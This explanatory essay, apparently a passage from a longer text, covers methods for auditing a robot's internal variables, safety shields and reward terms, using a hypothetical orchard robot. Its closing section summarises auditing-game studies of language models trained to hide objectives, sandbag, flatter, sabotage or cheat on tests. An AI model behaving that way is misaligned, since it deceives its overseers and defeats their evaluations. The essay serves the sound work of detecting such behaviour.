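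If swapping h changes nothing, the robot may be ignoring hunger or using another signal in its place, and swapping the suspected replacement can show which. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this kind on two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the pill's side. Agent B had trained with every combination. In the mazes familiar to A, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, B still went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was there, but A did so only 53.6% of the time, close to chance. When they changed the floor instead, A went to the side that floor had matched in training at least 98.7% of the time,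 while B went to each side about equally often.

For the orchard robot, the equivalent is to lower the energy reading e while keeping h fixed. A robot that has replaced hunger with e will head for the charger, and one that ignores its battery will carry on. The auditor has to guess the replacement first, and candidates include a charge light, dimmer headlights, a clock and the distance driven since the last charge. Déletang and colleagues warn that making this guess can be much harder than discovering the problem.

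A good swap also makes the rival explanations predict different actions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a test of robot arms that fails to do this. If the experimenter moves the requested object and the arm reaches for its old place, the arm may be following the familiar scene or may have learned to associate the object's name with that place. Asking for another object in an unchanged scene separates the two explanations. Three policies still went to the place of the scene's usual task. Others responded to the new instruction but went to a place they associated with it rather than to the object in the image. Similarly, a robot that responds to hunger may have learned to drive to the spot where the charger used to stand, so the auditor should move the charger in some swaps.

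A brief swap can miss an effect that happened earlier. Another of Déletang and colleagues' agents had no internal memory but had to remember a cue from the start of a corridor. It kept track of the cue by walking along one wall or the other, and chose the correct arm about 98% of the time. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it chose correctly in at most 11% of runs. An orchard robot could store its hunger similarly. It might turn towards the charger when h passes 0.8, then keep driving because the charger is in view. Changing h during the trip would have no effect, even though hunger started the trip.

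Holding h constant for a whole shift catches this. If h stays at 0.3, a robot that depends on hunger never sets out for the charger, and the auditor can measure the loss in apples. The test takes longer than a swap because the robot, or a simulation of it, has to complete the shift. An auditor should test a high value of h as well as a low one, since charging too often is a less obvious failure than getting stranded.

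Retraining is the test that takes the most compute. The auditor trains several networks without h and compares their harvests with those of networks trained with it. If the harvest falls, the task requires something that only h provided, so a robot that failed the swap test had failed to learn a useful response. If the harvest stays the same, h was unnecessary, but the robot could either be ignoring hunger or have replaced it.

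Retraining the robot with both h and e removed helps separate those cases. When one input can make up for the loss of another, Hooker and Mentch describe removing the correlated inputs together and retraining as the most reliable check they know of. If the harvest falls only when both are missing, the task needs information about the battery and e can supply it. If the harvest never falls, the robot can do the job without that information. The auditor still needs to swap e to find out what this particular robot does.

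### How many swaps are enough?

Suppose the auditor raises h from 0.1 to 0.9 in 60 situations and the robot never heads for the charger. Hunger may still have an effect that the test missed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a rule for the same problem. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n at the 95% confidence level. For 60 swaps, the limit is 3/60, so raising h could still send the robot to the charger in up to 5% of such situations.

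If hunger redirected the robot in 5% of situations, the chance of seeing no response in 60 independent swaps would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 swaps. Likewise, a robot that responds correctly in all 60 swaps may still fail in up to 5% of situations.

All of this assumes that the swaps are independent. If a network always gives the same answer to the same situation, repeating that situation 60 times amounts to a single swap. *Encoded but Not in Control* studied internal representations using 60 combinations of scene and object, drawn from only ten scenes. If the scene almost entirely determined the outcome in a set like this, the 60 cases would carry about as much information as ten, and zero responses in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%. The auditor should therefore take situations from different shifts,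 orchards and times of day, and count the shifts as well as the swaps.

The limit also applies only to the kind of situation the auditor sampled. If the designer added hunger to handle cold nights, when the battery drains in an hour, 300 swaps on warm afternoons reveal very little about it.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

The earlier objection to testing the clock robot applies to most swap tests, because they use combinations that never occurred in training, such as a full battery with h = 0.9.

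Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept only part of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of the change is unambiguous, because someone replaced the input and the output changed. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model. On this view, the swap test correctly shows what the finished robot does at h = 0.9 with a full battery.

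Hase and colleagues are concerned about what people infer from such a test. Readers expect the result to show what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's answer also depends on its random starting weights and on choices such as the strength of regularisation. They give the example of a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a blank marker that never appeared in this training. The model's answer for the marker can't come from the training data, so the importance score partly reflects arbitrary settings.

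An auditor with several networks from the same training script can check for this problem by running the same swaps on all of them. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data with two strongly correlated inputs, and the networks disagreed much more about input combinations far from the data than about those near it. If some orchard robots respond to hunger when their battery is full and others don't, the difference probably owes more to their random starting points than to anything they learned about hunger. Agreement is more reassuring, although networks with the same design can also extrapolate the same way.

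The auditor can also avoid unfamiliar combinations of inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes ways to restrict swaps so that the altered data stay close to the original distribution. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether scrambling an input forces a model to extrapolate, which compares the effect with that of scrambling an extra input unrelated to the others. If the robot sees a charge light that is wrong 5% of the time, the auditor can limit the swaps to combinations that occur. But if the network sees both h and e, and h is always 1 − e, no realistic swap can change one without the other.

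Hase and colleagues instead make the unusual inputs familiar. During training, they add a copy of each example with most of its words replaced but the correct label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to such inputs. For the orchard robot, the designer could hide h in some training episodes. But this encourages the network to read its battery level from e, which is always available, so the resulting robot may rely less on hunger than the original did. The designer should therefore decide before training whether to hide h, then audit the resulting robot for its own sake, not as a stand-in for one trained without hiding h.

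### Testing a gate

Auditing a gate starts with logging the actions the network proposes and the actions the robot executes. Suppose a fear gate limits the robot to 1 metre per second beside the ditch. If the network keeps proposing 3, the gate alone is keeping the robot slow. If the network proposes 1, it has either learned the limit or is proposing a low speed for some other reason.

If a gate subtracts 0.5f from the proposed speed, where f is the fear level, the gap between proposed and actual speed is always 0.5f, whatever the network has learned. The auditor should therefore look at the proposals themselves. If they rise by 0.5 metres per second for each unit of fear, the network is probably offsetting the gate. For a hunger gate with a threshold of 0.8, the auditor should look for an unusual number of charging trips that start when hunger is just below 0.8.

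Tracking how often the gate acts during training takes little extra work, but a falling count can be misleading. Suppose that in the first week the robot comes within two metres of the ditch on 200 trips, and the gate acts on 100 of them. In the tenth week it comes that close on ten trips, and the gate acts on five. Interventions have fallen by 95% because the robot goes near the ditch less often. The gate still acts on half of those trips, so the robot is no better at driving beside the ditch. A broken distance sensor would also reduce the number of interventions, so the auditor should use a separate source, such as a map, to count visits.

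The most direct test is to switch the gate off in a simulation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports doing this every 10,000 training steps, running the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield each time. In these tests, policies trained without a shield scored clearly better and broke the safety rules less often than policies trained with one. Repeating the test during training also shows when dependence on the gate develops.

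*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a more favourable result. The researchers trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then switched it off or phased it out. The agents continued to perform well because the shield had helped them find a hard-to-reach reward. Phasing it out worked better than removing it at once. However, only agents with an active shield always obeyed the safety rules. Pranger and Könighofer likewise found that an agent trained without a shield reached a reasonable reward but broke the rules throughout training. The auditor of the orchard robot should therefore count falls into the ditch separately from apples.

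Some gate-off runs should start beside the ditch, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. A robot that has learned to avoid the ditch will pass a run that starts among the trees, because it never gets near the edge. The number of runs matters even more here than in the swap test. Sixty runs without a fall are still consistent with a fall rate as high as 5%, which is far too high for a robot that passes the ditch every day. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a fall.

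If the designer added the gate only after training, a large gap between proposed and executed actions reflects what the network learned without it. The network may have learned an unsafe strategy that contradicts the gate, as *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) notes.

### Testing a reward term or a learning setting

Since a reward term or a learning rate no longer acts in a finished robot, the easiest evidence to get is in the training records. They should contain the hunger term at each step, the rest of the reward, the learning settings, and every dated version of the formulas. These records are useful for ruling out effects. If a faulty sensor kept the hunger term at zero throughout training, that term can't have shaped the weights. If the term varied, it may have had an effect, but the robot might have learned to recharge only because it collects fewer apples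 when its battery runs flat.

Next, the auditor can put the robot in unfamiliar situations. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a pill that was always in the southern part of a square room. It succeeded in 96.5% of ordinary test runs. When they moved the pill, the success rate fell to 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. For the orchard robot, an auditor could move the charger, install more chargers or fit brighter headlights. If the robot drives to where the charger used to be, its habit depends on the place. The test doesn't show whether the habit came from the hunger term.

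To find that out, the auditor needs to run the retraining comparison that defines absorption, with several robots of each kind. Suppose three robots that trained with hunger all recharge earlier than three that trained without it. If hunger made no difference, any three of the six robots would be equally likely to be the earliest to recharge. There are 20 ways to choose three robots from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20. With five robots of each kind, the figure is one in 252. The auditor has to choose the measure in advance, because anyone who tried enough measures would eventually find one that separates the groups by chance.

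The same robots can help classify one whose training records are missing. Déletang and colleagues trained one reference agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones. After watching an unknown agent take a single red pill, they calculated a 99.6% probability that it had been trained to collect red ones. The calculation assumes that the unknown agent was trained in one of these two ways. An orchard robot that recharges early may have been trained with hunger, but it may instead have been trained with a penalty for driving at night, which neither reference group had.

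Temperature is a partial exception, because a swap test can measure its effect on current choices. Measuring its effect on the robot's past experience still requires paired runs.

### The orchard robot's audit

The following table applies the tests to the orchard robot, with invented results. The routes belong to different versions of the robot.

| Route | Test | Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
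| Input | Raise h from 0.1 to 0.9 in 60 independent situations, with e fixed | It never heads for the charger | Hunger redirects it in at most about 5% of such situations |
| Input | Lower e from 0.9 to 0.1 in the same situations, with h fixed | It heads for the charger in 58 of 60 | The robot has replaced hunger with the energy reading |
| Input | Retrain without h, then without h and e | The harvest falls only when both are missing | The task needs battery information, and e can supply it |
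| Gate | Compare proposed and executed speeds beside the ditch | 3 and 1 metres per second | The gate is keeping the robot slow |
| Gate | Count visits to the ditch and interventions per visit | Visits fall by 95%; the gate still acts on half of them | The robot goes there less, but its driving there is no safer |
| Gate | Switch the gate off in simulation, starting beside the ditch | It falls in on 40 of 60 runs | The robot depends on the gate there |
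| Reward | Read the training records | The hunger term varied throughout | The term could have shaped the weights |
| Reward | Move the charger | It drives to the old position | The habit depends on place; its origin is unknown |
| Reward | Train five robots with hunger and five without | All five with hunger recharge early, and none of the others do | Training has very probably absorbed an effect of hunger |
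| Learning rate | Train five robots with hunger and five without | The groups overlap | No effect is evident, but a small one is possible |
| Temperature | Change h in the finished robot | It takes its preferred action more than 98% of the time at either value | Hunger barely affects current choices; its effect on past experience is unknown |

### Auditing games

Ten training runs are affordable for a small robot but too expensive for a large language model, and the auditor of a language model may not know which motive to leave out. Researchers have used auditing games to study how well people do in this situation. One group trains an objective or habit into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The trained-in objective has no variable that the auditors could swap, so these games are the closest evidence on finding absorbed motives.

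In 2025, Marks and co-authors at Anthropic ran such a game with four teams. Their model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where it makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was to satisfy these supposed preferences, and further training taught it not to reveal this. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This somewhat supports starting with the training records, but four teams are very few, and the game didn't show how much the data helped apart from the weights.

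*Diff Mining* (2026) re-examined this model with a method that resembles a paired run, comparing the words a model is likely to produce before and after fine-tuning. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the false claims. One claim was about answers in Spanish that mention colours, and colour words stood out when the comparison used Spanish or multilingual text. So even an auditor who has both versions of a model needs to test them in suitable situations.

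In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could make ten guesses per model. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write varied openings of texts for the audited model to continue.

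The result depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs when models learned from documents describing the behaviour and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% when models learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training against confessing, and there no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An audit method that works on models trained one way may therefore fail on models trained another way.

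Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had good evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. In the audit of a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor of a hunger term has an advantage because the designer's formula supplies the hypothesis. But the auditor can't infer from the formula a side effect such as knocking the energy sensor against a post, so finding one would be more like playing an auditing game.

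Auditors in these games can also accuse harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners to pick out models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on tests. The opposing team had given harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors misjudged most of the models, and did only somewhat better once they could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

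Auditors did better in an easier game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The game mixed three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work with two that didn't, and none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what they did. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but these cases didn't show up in the averages. An auditor who looks only at the orchard robot's average harvests could miss a rare failure in the same way.

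An audit needs a control model with no hidden behaviour to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on answers from a language model with no implanted behaviour. The auditor concluded that there was no hidden behaviour only 49% or 53% of the time, depending on the prompt.

The auditor's instructions can also change the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had an AI auditor design situations to measure how often coding models cheated on impossible tasks. When they gave the auditor records of the model's behaviour on a related test, the average cheating score in one case rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Giving the auditor only a summary of that test produced most of the increase. Anyone comparing robots trained with and without hunger should therefore use the same auditor, instructions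 and situations for both groups, preferably without telling the auditor which group is which.
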